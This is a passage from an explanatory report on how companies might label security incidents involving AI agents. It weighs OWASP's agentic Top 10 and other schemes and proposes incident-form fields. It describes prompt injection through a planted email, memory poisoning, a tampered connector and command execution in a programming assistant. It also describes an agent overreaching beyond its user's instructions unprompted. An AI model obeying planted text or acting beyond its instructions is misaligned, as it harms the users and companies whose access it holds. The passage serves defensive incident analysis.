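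### OWASP's list for agentic applications

OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software weaknesses, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for people who build and secure agents. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) dates the list's launch post, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, to December 2025. Kron names five of the concerns on the list: goal hijacking, privilege abuse, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents. An older OWASP list, for language-model applications in general, includes "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more authority than it should.

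The planted email is clearly goal hijacking. If the agent had saved the instruction in its long-term memory and obeyed it a week later, memory poisoning would fit too. Overreach could be excessive agency or a rogue agent, depending on whether the analyst attributes it to the permissions or the model. Ruth's theft fits OWASP's entries poorly because they describe weaknesses to repair, and the agent may have had none. She did abuse a privilege, but it was her own, and the agent worked as its developer intended.

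An engineer can act on the list more directly than on any insider label, but one label can still cover problems that need different fixes. Chu examined two real incidents that both fall under "insecure plugin design" on the older OWASP list. In one, a tampered connector for the email service Postmark silently copied outgoing mail to an attacker. In the other, text in a project's files could make GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, run commands on the programmer's computer. A company could have stopped the connector by verifying it before installation, while the second problem calls for isolating the agent from what it reads. Chu sorted the incidents alone and is promoting a rival scheme, but the two fixes clearly differ.

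Google also treats agents as potential insider threats, in a framework it published in June 2026.

### Keeping the old categories and adding fields

A company could adopt none of these schemes, keep "malicious", "negligent" and "compromised", and add three fields to its incident form:

- **Who instructed the harmful step?** The employee, a colleague, an outsider, nobody, or unknown.
- **Whose access did the agent use?** The employee's, the agent's own, or somebody else's.
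- **Did the agent go beyond its instructions?** Yes, no, or unclear.

The last field's definition needs to specify whose instructions count, or analysts will disagree. An agent that obeys a planted email follows the outsider's instructions but goes far beyond Ruth's. The simplest rule is to compare the agent's actions with the requests made from the user's account. By that rule, the agent went beyond its instructions when it obeyed the email, but not when the criminal signed in as Ruth and asked for the list.

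The table puts the five cases through each scheme. The placements follow from how each publisher describes its categories.

| Case | DTEX | Exabeam | Insider Threat Matrix | OWASP | Old category plus fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate direction | Adversarial use | Malicious employee, AI agent | Entries from motive to infringement | Privilege abuse, loosely | Malicious; employee instructed; not beyond instructions |
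| Careless delegation | Misaligned normal use | Negligent user, AI agent | Means and infringement | Excessive agency (older list) | Negligent; employee instructed; unclear |
| Account takeover | Adversarial use, if an outsider counts | Stolen credentials, AI agent | Means and infringement; an outsider's motive | Privilege abuse | Compromised; outsider instructed; not beyond instructions |
| Planted instructions | Compromised agent | AI agent | Means and infringement; an outsider's motive | Goal hijacking | Compromised; outsider instructed; beyond instructions |
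| Unprompted overreach | Misaligned normal use | AI agent | Infringement with no clear motive | Rogue agents or excessive agency | None; nobody instructed; beyond instructions |

Only the last column gives each case its own entry, and it does so by combining answers, since "compromised" still covers both the stolen login and the planted email. Those two cases differ in whether the agent went beyond its instructions, which also affects the response. If the agent stayed within its instructions, the IT staff should lock Ruth's account. If it went beyond them, they should find the text that steered it and check which other agents have read that text.

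The table omits the access field because the agent used Ruth's permissions in every row. The field becomes useful when a company gives agents permissions of their own. An insider who got an update agent to delete security logs would be labelled "malicious", and the access used would be "the agent's own". The company would then know that cutting the employee's permissions isn't enough, because the next employee could make the same request. In the spreadsheet example, the form would show that Ruth gave the instruction and that the agent used her colleague's access, so nobody would mistake the colleague for the thief.

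Overreach is the weak point, as it was for the three labels alone. The category box needs a new value, "none", and people who want a separate category for agents could fairly reply that "none" is such a category under another name. But "none" commits the company to less. It means that no employee was malicious or careless and no outsider was in control, while "autonomous insider" adds the claim that the software is an insider, which the investigators don't need to settle. If they later find that the IT department ignored a warning about the agent, they can change "none" to "negligent" and leave the other answers as they are.

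The fields can also be misleading. Suppose Ruth's agent sends a proper email through a tampered connector like the Postmark one. The agent did what she asked, so the answer to the last question is "no", yet an attacker has received her message. The engineers need to know which component failed. OWASP's list covers that better than any question about insiders, so the company can add an OWASP entry to the same file.

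Researchers who classify attacks on agents have taken a similar approach. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) does not sort threats into internal and external, because one attack may cross several boundaries. A malicious document can come from outside, alter the agent's reasoning, remain in its memory and later trigger an unauthorised action. The survey instead classifies threats by where in the system they appear, which boundary they cross and which security property they violate. None of these dimensions identifies an employee, so an insider-risk programme couldn't copy them unchanged, but the reasoning applies equally to Ruth's cases.

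The values above allow 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations, or 180 with the four possible entries in the category box. A company with a dozen agent incidents a year would learn nothing by comparing combinations, so it should count the answers to each question separately. Even a few extra questions annoy busy analysts, who may start to tick "unknown" out of habit.

Companies would also gain more if they all used the same questions. These could be added as fields to CERT's format for insider case records, for example. CMU SEI (2024) publishes the format on GitHub and accepts requests for improvements, so a programme could propose the fields without waiting for CISA to revise its guide.

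New labels do have an advantage over fields because people notice them. A security chief who wants money to monitor agents will probably get further with "non-human insider" than with an extra column in a database. But Kron, Hempel, DTEX and Exabeam all say the familiar human risks remain, so none of them is asking companies to drop the old categories.

The logs determine how often analysts will have to enter "unknown" in the new fields. Chu cites a test of tools for auditing agents in which, under normal operating conditions, every tool lost at least 30% of the evidence about what had caused what.
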